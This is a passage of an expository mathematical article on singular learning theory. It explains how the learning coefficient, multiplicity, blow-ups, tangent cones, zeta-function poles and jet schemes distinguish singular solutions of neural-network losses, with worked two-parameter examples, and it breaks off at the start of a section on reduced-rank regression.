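# Geometric invariants of singularities beyond the learning coefficient

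## The learning coefficient and what it leaves out

Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, describes how Bayesian inference behaves when many settings of a model's parameters give the same predictions. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, written λ, which Sumio Watanabe introduced in 2001. λ is a positive rational number that measures how much of the parameter space lies close to a perfect fit. It equals half the number of parameters in a classical model but can be far smaller in a neural network, where it depends on the shape of the loss around the parameters that fit.

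Two solutions can have the same λ even when the loss has quite different shapes around them. Mathematicians have other quantities that describe such shapes in finer detail. It depends on the model whether these quantities distinguish solutions with the same λ, and whether that distinction reflects a difference in how the solutions compute their answers. So far, both questions have been answered only in particular cases.

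### Models, priors and the zero set

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x | w), one for each vector w of d real parameters. For a neural network, w lists all the weights. Bayesian inference starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density over the parameters before any data arrive. After n independent observations, the posterior density at w is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)), where the training loss Lₙ(w) is the average of −log p(x | w) over the observations.

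The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution q to the model at w is

K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x | w)] dx.

K(w) is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the parameters where the model matches the true distribution. These parameters form the zero set. The simplest form of the theory assumes that the zero set is not empty and that K is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. It also assumes that the variance of the log-likelihood ratio is at most a constant multiple of its mean.

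Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call a model regular if distinct parameters always give distinct distributions and the Fisher information matrix is everywhere positive definite, and singular otherwise. At a true parameter, the Fisher information matrix is the Hessian of K, its matrix of second derivatives. Linear regression is regular. The online introduction *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* lists mixture models, hidden Markov models, reduced-rank regression and layered neural networks as singular.

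Neural networks have whole families of equally good parameters because one weight can make another irrelevant, or compensate for it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a weight matrix with a column of zeros: the corresponding row of the matrix before it can then change freely without any effect on the output. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, uses a network small enough to write out in full. It has one input x, one hidden unit that raises its input to a fixed power, an input weight a and an output weight b. With the power set to two, the network computes

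f(x) = b a² x².

Doubling a and dividing b by four does not change the function, so each function cx² with c ≠ 0 comes from a curve of parameters. The zero function comes from any pair with a = 0 or b = 0, and these pairs form two lines that cross at the origin. If the data are the network's outputs plus Gaussian noise, K is a constant times (ba² − c)², which becomes a constant times a⁴b² for the zero function.

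### The volume formula and the zeta function

Write V(ε) for the prior probability of the region where K(w) ≤ ε. As ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where C is a positive constant, the exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number between 1 and d called the multiplicity. In a regular model K is a quadratic bowl around a single point. The region is then an ellipsoid whose radius is of order √ε and whose volume is of order ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, notes that λ falls below d/2 as soon as the Hessian has determinant zero at some point of the zero set where the prior is positive. A smaller λ means that near-optimal parameters are more plentiful. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, also read λ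 as a quantity of information: it is roughly the number of extra bits that it takes to specify a good enough parameter when the permitted error halves.

To compute the volume for the small network, let a and b be uniform on the square from −1 to 1, suppose the true function is zero, and drop the constant in front of a⁴b². For a given a, the weight b must lie within √ε/a² of zero. Integrating over a gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. Counting parameters would give λ = 1. If the true function is instead cx² with c ≠ 0, the region is a strip of width of order √ε around a smooth curve, and λ = 1/2.

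A logarithm appears if the hidden unit is linear, so that the network computes bax. For the zero function, K is then proportional to a²b² (Levine's example), and the area is 2√ε log(1/ε) + 4√ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

An equivalent definition uses the zeta function of K,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw.

The integral converges when the real part of z is positive, and the function it defines extends to the whole complex plane apart from poles, all at negative rational numbers. The largest pole is at −λ, and its order is m. This agrees with the volume formula because the prior density of t, the value of K, behaves like t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1) near zero, and integrating t^z against it produces a multiple of 1/(z + λ)^m. For a⁴b² on the square, ζ(z) = 1/((4z+1)(2z+1)), with simple poles at −1/4 and −1/2. For a²b² it is 1/(2z+1)², with a double pole at −1/2.

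These integrals are easy because K is already a monomial. For a general analytic K, Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees new coordinates u₁, …, u_d that bring it to the same form. They come from repeated blow-ups, changes of coordinates that replace a point or subspace by the set of directions through it. In each patch of the new coordinates K becomes a product of even powers u_j^(2k_j), and the prior density, with the Jacobian of the change of coordinates, becomes a positive function times a product of powers |u_j|^(h_j). Then

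λ = the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j),

taken over all coordinates and all patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that tie for that minimum. One ratio out of a longer list therefore fixes λ. In the example a⁴b² the ratio for a is 1/4 and the ratio for b is 1/2, and any other ratio for b above 1/4 would have given the same λ and m.

### The free energy and competing solutions

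The statistical importance of λ comes from the free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model and its prior together assign to the data:

Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw.

Watanabe's theorem gives its form for large n,

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1),

where w₀ is any point of the zero set and O(1) stands for a random term that stays bounded in probability. The online notes *Introduction to Singular Learning Theory* set out the steps that connect this expansion with the volume. Replace Lₙ by its average over datasets, which differs from K only by a constant. The integral of exp(−nK) against the prior gets almost all its value from parameters where K is at most of order 1/n, so it has the size of V(1/n), which is n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) up to a constant. Its negative logarithm supplies the two middle terms of the formula. The random difference between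 Lₙ and its average contributes only to the bounded term, and proving that is the harder part of the theorem.

In a regular model λ log n becomes (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models. The coefficient λ also appears in the prediction error. If one predicts by averaging over the posterior, the expected divergence from the truth is λ/n to leading order.

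The expansion holds as well when the integral runs only over a small neighbourhood of one solution, with the λ and m of that neighbourhood. This makes it possible to compare two solutions w₁ and w₂ that give the same distribution. Their training losses are equal on every dataset, so the terms in n cancel, and

(posterior mass near w₁) / (posterior mass near w₂) ≈ R · n^(λ₂−λ₁) · (log n)^(m₁−m₂),

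where the factor R is random but stays of constant order. The small network can output zero because its input weight is zero or because its output weight is zero. Near a = 0, b = 1/2 the divergence behaves like a⁴ and λ is 1/4. Near a = 1/2, b = 0 it behaves like b² and λ is 1/2. The posterior mass near the dead input weight therefore grows relative to the mass near the dead output weight like n^(1/4), which is a factor of ten at n = 10,000, apart from R.

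*Patterning* (2026) concludes that λ determines which algorithm the posterior favours among alternatives of equal loss, a principle it calls "internal model selection". This is right in the limit of large n when the coefficients differ. When they are equal, the ratio above contains only a power of log n and the constant-order factor. Even when they differ, smaller terms can decide which algorithm the posterior favours on a real dataset. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) expect some lower-order terms to play a significant role in inferring programs from examples, and they call the learning coefficient a starting point but "not the complete story". *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives a similar expansion for reinforcement learning, with regret in place of the loss. There too the prior enters only through terms of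 constant order, which can matter a good deal when n is small.

When two solutions give different distributions, the posterior mass near each depends on its expected loss as well as its λ. Suppose w₁ is correct and the expected loss at w₂ is higher by δ. The mass near w₂ then shrinks like exp(−nδ), which a lower λ can offset only up to some n. If δ = 0.01 and λ is lower by 5 at w₂, more of the posterior mass lies near w₂ until n reaches about 4,200, where 0.01n overtakes 5 log n (ignoring smaller terms). Watanabe calls such a jump of the posterior from one region to another a phase transition.

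This theory describes Bayesian posteriors, but engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent. Levine treats it as an open question whether gradient descent selects among solutions in the same way.

### A solution together with its neighbourhood

Training leaves a network at one particular parameter, so Lau and colleagues define a local learning coefficient for such a point. Around a local minimum w₀ of the expected loss, they choose a ball small enough that the loss is never lower than at w₀. The volume of the region in the ball where the loss is within ε of this minimum again behaves like ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1), now with a local λ and a local m. The global λ is the smallest local coefficient over the zero set. The local coefficient does not change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, as should be true of a measure of complexity, because the same model can be written in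 many coordinate systems.

Researchers tend to leave out the multiplicity at this point. Lau and colleagues state the local free energy formula with a remainder smaller than log log n, which is correct only if the local multiplicity m is 1. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, introduces the local multiplicity along with λ but measures complexity by λ alone. λ is also the quantity researchers estimate in practice, by sampling parameters around the trained one.

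λ and m are two facts about a richer object, the germ of K at w₀, which is the function K considered only in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of that point. Murfet and Troiani use germs to represent programs. They start from the codes of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, and embed these discrete codes in a continuous space of noisy ones. A universal machine that runs a noisy code has some probability of misreading each entry. An ordinary program is then a point in the space, and the germ at that point records how errors in the code, singly and in combination, change the output. Two programs that are right on all the inputs can have different germs.

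A learned algorithm, in the same sense, is a parameter together with its neighbourhood. The weights alone determine everything a network computes, and the neighbourhood adds how the network responds to small changes in them. The approach assumes that these responses reveal internal structure, which is reasonable but unproven. The germ also depends on choices outside the program. In Murfet and Troiani's setting, these are the universal machine, the way they smooth it and the number of steps it runs. In any model, they include the parametrisation and the distribution of inputs. A difference between two germs could come from one of these choices, so attributing it to a difference between two algorithms requires an argument.

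### When two solutions share a coefficient

Two germs with the same λ may differ in some other quantity, and that difference may or may not concern how the function is computed. The small network contains such a pair, at the origin and at the point a = 0, b = 1/2. At both points, λ is 1/4, m is 1 and the Hessian is zero, but the zero set is two crossing lines near the origin and a single line near the other point.

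Near the crossing at the origin, small changes to the weights can produce functions cx² with c of either sign. Near a = 0, b = 1/2, they produce only c ≥ 0, because c = ba² and b stays positive. It is less clear that the two points represent different algorithms for computing zero. The hidden unit's input is zero at both, and the only difference is that the output weight is also zero at the origin. The geometry distinguishes the two points, but deciding how much the difference matters requires a judgement about the network.

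Several quantities are candidates for telling such germs apart:

- The multiplicity m already stands in the free energy formula, where its effect is only of order log log n.
- The singular fluctuation ν is half the limiting expected functional variance, that is, half the posterior variance of the log-likelihood of each data point, summed over the data; *Dead Directions* (2026) assigns it the gap between generalisation and training loss, and λ the free energy and the generalisation loss itself.
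- The tangent cone is the set of limiting directions along which the zero set approaches the point, one line or two in the example above.
- The rank of the Hessian counts the independent directions in which K rises quadratically, and it can be zero although K is not constant, which is why *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* rejects it as a general measure of effective dimension.
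- The full data of a resolution comprise all the exponents k_j and h_j and the way the patches fit together, though the exponents alone are not an invariant, because one function has many resolutions.

The meaning of a difference in any of these quantities depends on what is being compared. If two parameters give the same function, both lie in the zero set of the same K, their training losses agree on every dataset, and the posterior weighs them directly against each other. Here "the same function" means only that they agree on inputs that the data distribution produces, because K is an average over those inputs. Two networks in the same zero set can therefore disagree on other inputs. Murfet and Troiani, for instance, require a program to be correct only on a fixed finite set of inputs. Levine points out that a test on fresh data from the same distribution cannot distinguish two mechanisms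 of this kind, although they may behave differently once the inputs change. A geometric quantity that distinguished them would therefore provide information that the test results lack.

One can also compare two functions. Each has its own K and zero set, and its learning coefficient measures how hard it is to learn when it is the truth. In the small network, the zero function has λ = 1/4 and every other function has λ = 1/2, so the coefficient distinguishes zero from the rest. Graziani proves that in other cases the coefficient does not distinguish a special function from a typical one. The functions that a polynomial network can represent form a geometric set, which can have singular points. One kind is a node, a function that two or more families of parameters produce, with no symmetry of the network connecting those families. Suppose that at every real parameter for this function, only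 the network's symmetries leave the function unchanged to first order. Then m = 1 and λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the symmetry group, the same values as at a typical function.

This agreement arises because, near each such parameter, the map from parameters to functions is a linear projection in suitable coordinates, just as it is for a typical function. The same fact matters for every candidate in the list. No invariant of the map's germ at a single parameter can detect the node, since the node comes from how several sheets of functions meet. At a cusp, the map loses rank at some parameter, and Graziani shows that λ drops below the typical value if that parameter is real and lies inside the parameter domain.

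## Losses with two parameters: blow-ups, multiplicity and tangent cones

Losses with two parameters are simple enough to work out by hand, and they already show many of the ways in which solutions with the same learning coefficient can differ. Let x and y be the parameters (not a network's inputs), and suppose that the loss K vanishes at the origin. Three standard examples are the line K = x², the crossing K = x²y² and the cusp K = (y² − x³)². The zero set of the line is the vertical axis, and the zero set of the crossing is both axes. The zero set of the cusp is a curve that comes to a sharp point at the origin and turns back to the side it came from.

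The prior does not affect λ or m, provided that it is smooth and positive at the origin, because its density near the origin then lies between two positive constants. Aoyagi (2025) proves this in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*.

### The line and the crossing

The losses for the line and the crossing are already monomials, so they need no blow-up. For the line, 2k = 2 and h = 0, so the only ratio is 1/2, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1. The crossing has loss a²b², which is the loss of the linear network bax when the true function is zero. Both coordinates give the ratio 1/2, so λ is also 1/2, but m = 2.

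The extra logarithm in the volume comes from the shape of the region where K ≤ ε. For the line, this region is a strip of constant width, with area 4√ε inside the square [−1, 1]². For the crossing, y ranges from −√ε/|x| to √ε/|x| at each x, so the stretch between x and 2x has area 2√ε log 2, whatever x is. About ten such doublings fit between √ε and 1 when ε is one in a million, and their number grows like log(1/ε). Since each doubling adds the same area, the total area has a factor of log(1/ε).

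At any other point of the two axes, the crossing looks like the line, with λ = 1/2 and m = 1. The zero set therefore has five strata, the four half-axes and the origin. λ is the same on all five, and m differs only at the origin. In the linear network, the origin is the solution where both weights are zero, and the half-axes are the solutions where exactly one weight is zero.

At equal λ, the posterior odds of the crossing against a smooth point contain a factor log n, which is about 14 at n = 10⁶, the same as the effect of a 0.19 difference in λ. The constant factors in the odds are of comparable size. Within a square of half-width 1 centred on each point, the area where K ≤ 10⁻⁶ is 7.9 times as large for the crossing as for the smooth point. With half-width 0.1, the ratio is 33, because the strip around the smooth point becomes shorter while much of the crossing's region lies close to the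 origin. One unit of multiplicity is therefore a modest advantage, and its size on a given dataset depends on how large a neighbourhood of each point one considers.

### Sums and products of losses

The effect of m can add up in larger models. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves two rules for losses K₁ and K₂ that depend on separate sets of parameters:

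- For the sum K₁ + K₂, λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m = m₁ + m₂ − 1.
- For the product K₁K₂, λ is the smaller of λ₁ and λ₂, with the m that belongs to it. If λ₁ = λ₂, then m = m₁ + m₂.

The rule for sums holds because the integral of exp(−n(K₁ + K₂)) splits into two factors, whose powers of n and of log n multiply. The rule for products holds because the zeta function splits too, so two poles at the same place combine into one of higher order. The crossing is the product of two lines, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1 + 1 = 2 again. Both rules apply only when the two losses share no parameters. For example, x² times x² is x⁴, which has λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

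If a model has k independent parts, each with a crossing for its loss, the sum rule gives λ = k/2 and m = k + 1. If each part has a line instead, λ is still k/2 but m is 1. The odds between the two models contain the factor (log n)^k, which for k = 10 and n = 10⁶ is about 2.5 × 10¹¹, or about 10⁹ once the constants for squares of half-width 1 are included. In the free energy of the model with crossings, the term (m − 1) log log n is 38 per cent of λ log n at this n, for any k. Dropping m, as is usually done, is therefore harmless for a single crossing but unsafe for a model with many independent ones. The layers of a real network share parameters, however, so the multiplicity there requires a separate calculation.

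### Three blow-ups of the cusp

The cusp is not a monomial in any coordinates near the origin, so finding its λ requires a resolution. Write f = y² − x³, so that K = f². To blow up the origin, put

x = x₁, y = x₁y₁.

The new coordinate y₁ = y/x is a slope. The points with x₁ = 0 all map to the origin, and each stands for one direction through it. Together they form the exceptional curve E₁. (A second patch, with the roles of x and y exchanged, covers the vertical direction.) The Jacobian of the substitution is x₁, and

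K = x₁⁴ (y₁² − x₁)².

What remains of the cusp is the smooth parabola x₁ = y₁², but it touches E₁ at y₁ = 0 without crossing it. In normal crossing form, curves must cross at a non-zero angle, so the point of contact needs another blow-up. With x₁ = x₂y₂ and y₁ = y₂,

K = x₂⁴ y₂⁶ (y₂ − x₂)², with total Jacobian x₂ y₂².

Three curves now pass through one point: E₁ at x₂ = 0, the new exceptional curve E₂ at y₂ = 0, and the cusp at y₂ = x₂. Normal crossing form allows only two, which forces a third blow-up. With x₂ = x₃ and y₂ = x₃y₃,

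K = x₃¹² y₃⁶ (y₃ − 1)², with total Jacobian x₃⁴ y₃².

At every point at most two curves meet, and they cross at a non-zero angle. The other patches contain the same curves, together with E₁. Each curve contributes one ratio:

| Curve | 2k | h | (h+1)/2k |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cusp itself | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| E₁ | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| E₂ | 6 | 2 | 1/2 |
| E₃ | 12 | 4 | 5/12 |

The minimum is λ = 5/12, and only E₃ attains it, so m = 1.

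A scaling argument confirms the value. Near the origin, the region K ≤ ε extends to order ε^(1/6) in x and order ε^(1/4) in y, so its area is of order ε^(5/12). Away from the origin, the region is a strip around a smooth curve, and its area is only of order √ε.

At smooth points of the same curve λ is 1/2, so the posterior mass near the tip grows relative to the mass near such a point like n^(1/12). At n = 10⁶ that is a factor of 3.2, well below the factor of log n ≈ 14 that a crossing gains from its multiplicity. Ignoring constants, n^(1/12) overtakes log n only at about n = 10²⁰. The rule that λ outweighs m holds in the limit, but for a difference in λ as small as 1/12 it takes effect only when n is far larger than any dataset.

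The crossing and the cusp also show why a count of vanishing derivatives is a poor substitute for λ. The order of vanishing of a function at a point is the degree of the lowest term in its Taylor series. Geometers often call this the multiplicity, but it is a different quantity from m. Benito, Faber and Smith (2013) point out in *Measuring Singularities with Frobenius* that xy and y² − x³ both have order two, although the cusp is clearly more singular. The corresponding losses both have order four but different values of λ.

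### Tangent cones

The tangent cone records the directions in which the zero set arrives at a point. Let f be a polynomial with the same zero set as K, and let f_p be the sum of its terms of lowest degree p. At the point reached by going a distance t in the direction u, f equals t^p times f_p(u) plus terms that vanish with t. If points of the zero set approach the origin along u, then f_p(u) must be zero. Algebraic geometers accordingly define the tangent cone as the zero set of f_p:

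- For the line, f = x, and the cone is the vertical axis.
- For the crossing, f = xy, and the cone consists of both axes.
- For the cusp, f = y² − x³ has the lowest-degree part y², and the cone is the horizontal axis, counted twice.

Over the real numbers, f_p can vanish in directions that the zero set never takes. For example, the real cusp reaches the origin only from the side where x is positive, but its f_p vanishes along the whole horizontal axis. The mismatch is more serious for the loss y⁴ + x⁶, which vanishes only at the origin and so has no limiting directions, although its lowest-degree term y⁴ vanishes along the horizontal axis. By the sum rule, this loss has λ = 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12 and m = 1, the same as the cusp. Its order and lowest-degree term also match those of the cusp's K. Yet at the tip of the cusp one can change the parameters without changing the distribution, which is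 impossible at the zero of y⁴ + x⁶.

The first blow-up displays the cone. Substituting y = xs into f gives

f(x, xs) = x^p [f_p(1, s) + x f_{p+1}(1, s) + …].

Once the factor x^p is removed, the remaining factor vanishes on the exceptional curve x = 0 exactly where f_p(1, s) = 0, at the slopes of the tangent lines. For the crossing, these are two different points of E₁ (one of them in the second patch), so a blow-up separates the two lines. For the cusp, f_p(1, s) is s², and its double root is the point where the parabola touches E₁. This repeated tangent direction made the second and third blow-ups necessary.

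Repeated tangent directions can also lower λ further. If the zero set of f_p is p distinct real lines, one blow-up is enough. The exceptional curve then has 2k = 2p and h = 1, so λ = 1/p for p ≥ 2. *Log canonical thresholds of high multiplicity reduced plane curves* (2023) gives a formula for curves of degree d with a point of order d − 1. The threshold of f, which over the complex numbers corresponds to 2λ here, is 2/(d−1) unless a repeated tangent direction makes it smaller. For the cusp, d = 3, so 2/(d−1) = 1, but the repeated direction lowers the threshold to 5/6.

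The cone does not determine how far λ falls. The curves y² = x^q, with q odd and at least 3, all have the same doubled tangent line. For the losses (y² − x^q)², a formula in *The dimension of jet schemes of singular varieties* (Mustață, 2014) gives λ = 1/4 + 1/(2q), which is 5/12 for q = 3 and 19/68, or about 0.28, for q = 17. The pair (λ, m) does not determine the cone either, since three lines through a point and an isolated zero can share both values, so the cone and the pair are complementary.

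### Losses with equal λ and equal m

To see how much λ and m leave open, compare

K = x⁴ + y¹² and K = x⁶ + y⁶.

Losses of these types arise in regression. When the true function is zero, the model x²u + y⁶u² with input u has a loss comparable to x⁴ + y¹², and the model x³u + y³u² has a loss comparable to x⁶ + y⁶. The sum rule gives λ = 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 for the first model and λ = 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 for the second, with m = 1 for both. The constants are also close. Where the prior density is 1, the integral of exp(−nK) is about 3.47 n^(−1/3) for K = x⁴ + y¹² and 3.44 n^(−1/3) for K = x⁶ + y⁶.

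The two losses vanish to different orders, 4 and 6. The order restricts λ only loosely. In Mustață's survey, the threshold lies between 1 divided by the order and the number of parameters divided by the order. With two parameters, the range is 1/4 to 1/2 at order 4 and 1/6 to 1/3 at order 6, and both ranges include 1/3.

Lin conjectures that the points with a given λ and m form strata, and that the order is constant along each of them. He adds that λ would then have to be smallest at a point of highest order. This last claim can be true only among neighbouring points. For example, the function (x⁶ + y⁶)(x − 1)⁴ vanishes to order 6 at the origin, where λ is 1/3, but λ is smaller along the line x = 1, where it is 1/4 and the order is only 4.

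A further difference lies in the later poles of the zeta function. Lin shows that the integral of exp(−nK) against the prior has a full expansion in terms n^(−α) (log n)^(i−1), with one group of terms for each pole −α. The pole after −λ gives the leading correction. For K = x^a + y^b with a and b even, one can find the poles by expanding the prior in powers of x and y. A term x^i y^j contributes the exponent

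α = (i+1)/a + (j+1)/b

if i and j are even, and nothing otherwise, because the two halves of the integral cancel. For x⁴ + y¹², the smallest exponent after 1/3 comes from y² and equals 1/4 + 3/12 = 1/2. For x⁶ + y⁶, it comes from x² or y² and equals 2/3. The next poles are therefore −1/2 and −2/3, provided that the prior contains the relevant square terms, as a generic smooth prior does.

The same comparison works for the other losses. When the zero set contains a curve, the smooth part of the curve contributes a pole at −1/2, because K vanishes there to order two.

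| K | Zero set near the origin | Order | λ | m | Next pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (y² − x³)² | cusp | 4 | 5/12 | 1 | −1/2 |
| y⁴ + x⁶ | origin only | 4 | 5/12 | 1 | −3/4 |
| x⁴ + y¹² | origin only | 4 | 1/3 | 1 | −1/2 |
| x⁶ + y⁶ | origin only | 6 | 1/3 | 1 | −2/3 |
| x²y²(x − y)² | three lines | 6 | 1/3 | 1 | −1/2 |

The last two rows agree in λ, m and order, but one solution is isolated and the other lies on three lines of solutions.

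Later poles are hard to observe in a posterior. Relative to the leading term, the correction is of order n^(−1/6) for x⁴ + y¹² and n^(−1/3) for x⁶ + y⁶, which at n = 10⁶ is a tenth and a hundredth, up to constants. The free energy of an actual dataset also contains a random term that does not shrink with n. Lin's expansion uses K in place of the training loss and leaves that term out. Later poles are therefore more useful for classifying singularities than for predicting which solution has the most posterior probability. Algebraic geometry has a related list, the jumping numbers, which Benito and colleagues describe as higher-order analogues of the threshold.

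### Jets

Another family of invariants comes from polynomial paths through the parameter space. An ℓ-jet is a path x(t), y(t) that one knows only up to the power t^ℓ. The ℓ-th jet scheme J_ℓ of the curve f = 0 consists of all the ℓ-jets for which f(x(t), y(t)) has no terms up to t^ℓ. For ℓ = 0 it is the curve itself, and for ℓ = 1 it consists of the curve's points with their tangent vectors. At a singular point, more jets satisfy the condition than at a smooth one. Mustaţă, in *Singularities of Pairs via Jet Schemes*, proves that the growth of their number determines the log canonical threshold:

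threshold of f = d − max over ℓ of (dim J_ℓ)/(ℓ+1),

where d is the number of parameters. Let c_q be the number of independent conditions on a path that make f vanish along it to order q. The formula then states that the threshold is the smallest value of c_q/q.

At a smooth point of a curve, each further order of vanishing adds one condition, so c_q = q and the threshold is 1. For y² − x³ to vanish to order 6 along a path through the origin of the cusp, x(t) must start at t² or later and y(t) at t³ or later. This removes two coefficients from x and three from y, so there are five conditions and the ratio c_q/q is 5/6. Mustaţă shows that the pattern then repeats, with five new conditions for every six further orders, and that no ratio is smaller. Since K is the square of f, its λ is half of 5/6, or 5/12. The numbers 5 and 6 also appear in the resolution, where E₃ has h + 1 = 5 and f vanishes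 along it to order 6.

For the crossing, c_q is q, as for a smooth curve. The product x(t)y(t) vanishes to order q if x starts at t^a and y at t^(q−a), which imposes q conditions for every a from 0 to q. The jet schemes of the line and the crossing therefore have the same dimensions, although m differs. However, the jets of the crossing form q + 1 families of equal dimension, compared with one family for the line.

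The dimensions separate x⁴ + y¹² from x⁶ + y⁶. For x⁶ + y⁶ to vanish to order 5, the path only has to start at the origin, which is two conditions. For x⁴ + y¹², the same two conditions give only order 4, and order 5 takes a third. At order 12 both need four conditions, which gives them the same ratio, 4/12 = 1/3. Mustață's survey gives a formula for every c_q in terms of the exponents of a resolution, so the whole sequence contains far more information about the resolution than λ does. Only the smallest ratio in the sequence appears in the free energy formula.

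Mustaţă's theorem applies over the complex numbers, where the threshold can differ from λ. For x² + y² + z² the complex threshold is 1, because the complex zero set is a surface, but the real zero set is a single point and λ is 3/2. In the two-parameter examples above, the real and complex values agree.

### What each invariant survives

An invariant is useful in practice only if it is unchanged by the simplifications that make a loss tractable. The most common simplification replaces K with a comparable function H, which satisfies c₁K ≤ H ≤ c₂K near the point for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. The region where H ≤ ε then contains the region where K ≤ ε/c₂ and lies inside the region where K ≤ ε/c₁. The constants don't change the power of ε or the power of the logarithm in the asymptotic volume of these regions, so H and K have the same λ and the same m.

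Lin uses this for models with finitely many outcomes. Near a true parameter, K is comparable to the sum of the squares (p_i(w) − q_i)², where p_i(w) and q_i are the model's and the true probability of outcome i. When the p_i are polynomials, this replaces the logarithms in K with polynomials. Similarly, Aoyagi proves that for regression with polynomial functions, K is comparable to the sum of the squared differences between the model's coefficients and the true ones. This is how the two regression models above lead to x⁴ + y¹² and x⁶ + y⁶.

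Comparable functions also have the same zero set, hence the same limiting directions, and they vanish to the same order. However, the later poles of their zeta functions can differ. On the interval from −1 to 1 with a uniform prior, the zeta function of x⁴ has its only pole at −1/4, while that of the comparable function x⁴(1 + x²) has another at −3/4. Finding the later poles for a network's loss therefore requires working with K itself, or at least tracking what the replacement changes.

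A smooth, invertible change of coordinates preserves λ, m and the order. It transforms the tangent cone by a linear map, so the number of distinct tangent lines stays the same, but the angles between them may change.

The exponents depend on the choice of resolution. For example, one can unnecessarily blow up the point where E₃ meets the cusp. This adds a curve with 2k = 12 + 2 = 14 and h = 4 + 0 + 1 = 5, which adds 3/7 to the list of ratios but leaves the minimum at 5/12. For plane curves, blowing up only where normal crossing form fails gives a definite list. Benito and colleagues note that in general there is no canonical way to resolve a singularity. Comparing two solutions by their full resolution data therefore requires either a convention for choosing the resolution or a quantity that is the same for every resolution, such as the dimensions of the jet schemes.

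### An exact algorithm for two parameters

Blow-ups by hand are impractical for polynomials of high degree. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) give what they believe is the first deterministic algorithm that finds the exact local λ of any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. It uses the Newton polygon instead of resolution. This polygon is the convex hull of the points (α, β) for every monomial x^α y^β in K, together with everything above and to the right of them. The diagonal enters the polygon at a point (δ, δ), and 1/δ is never less than λ. The two are equal if the coordinates suit the singularity.

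The test for suitable coordinates uses the terms of K that lie on one edge of the polygon. Setting x = 1 in these terms gives a polynomial in y, and none of its non-zero real roots may have multiplicity greater than δ. For the cusp, K = y⁴ − 2x³y² + x⁶, and all three terms lie on one edge, which the diagonal meets at δ = 12/5. The edge polynomial is (y² − 1)², whose roots have multiplicity 2, so the coordinates pass the test and λ = 5/12 follows without a blow-up.

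The test fails for K = (y − x)², where δ is 1 but the edge polynomial has a double root at y = 1. The algorithm then replaces y by y + x, which turns K into y², so δ = 2 and λ = 1/2.

Earlier versions of this method could run forever, for example on K = ((1 − x)y − x)², whose zero set is the curve y = x + x² + x³ + …. Each substitution removes one term of the series and leaves another double root, so δ approaches 2 without reaching it. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues solve this by bounding how many terms two different roots of a polynomial can share. Fewer than (d_y + ½)d_x rounds are enough, where d_x and d_y are the degrees of K in x and y. If the test still fails after that, λ is 1 divided by the largest multiplicity of a root, which is 1/2 in the example.

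They applied the algorithm to polynomial networks that use the same 2 × 2 weight matrix in each of L layers, with rows (x + y, x²) and (x², y²), and raise the hidden values to the power r between layers. At the origin, where the network computes zero, the exact values for r = 2 and L from 1 to 5 are 3/4, 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124. All the values they computed agree with

λ = 3(r − 1) / (4(r^L − 1)).

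The scaling argument for the cusp explains the formula. In the coordinates x and u = x + y, if x shrinks like t and u like t², every entry of the matrix shrinks like t². The output has degree 1 + r + … + r^(L−1) in these entries, so K shrinks like t raised to four times that sum. A region with these dimensions has area proportional to t³, and the formula is the area's exponent divided by K's. The leading part of K vanishes only at the origin, so no other ratio can be smaller.

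Exact values like these can be used to test sampling estimates of λ. In these networks, with r = 2 and one fixed setting of the sampler, the estimates were too low by 10 per cent at one layer and by 75 per cent at five. Such estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings, so tuning might reduce the errors.

The algorithm returns λ but not m, and it requires a polynomial comparable to K. Beyond two parameters, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no algorithm for λ that avoids resolution of singularities. The complex threshold can instead be found from the Bernstein-Sato polynomial, whose largest root is minus the threshold. The number −λ is also a root of this polynomial, but not always the largest, and they know of no way to tell which root it is.

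## Reduced-rank regression

The network bax has one input, one hidden unit and one output. With more of each it becomes reduced-rank regression, a linear regression whose coefficient matrix has at most a chosen rank. Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, found λ and m for every size of this model and every true function. Few models with many parameters have been solved this completely, which is why *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) uses it to compare estimates of λ with exact values.

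### The model and its zero set

The model has M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs:

y = BAx + noise.

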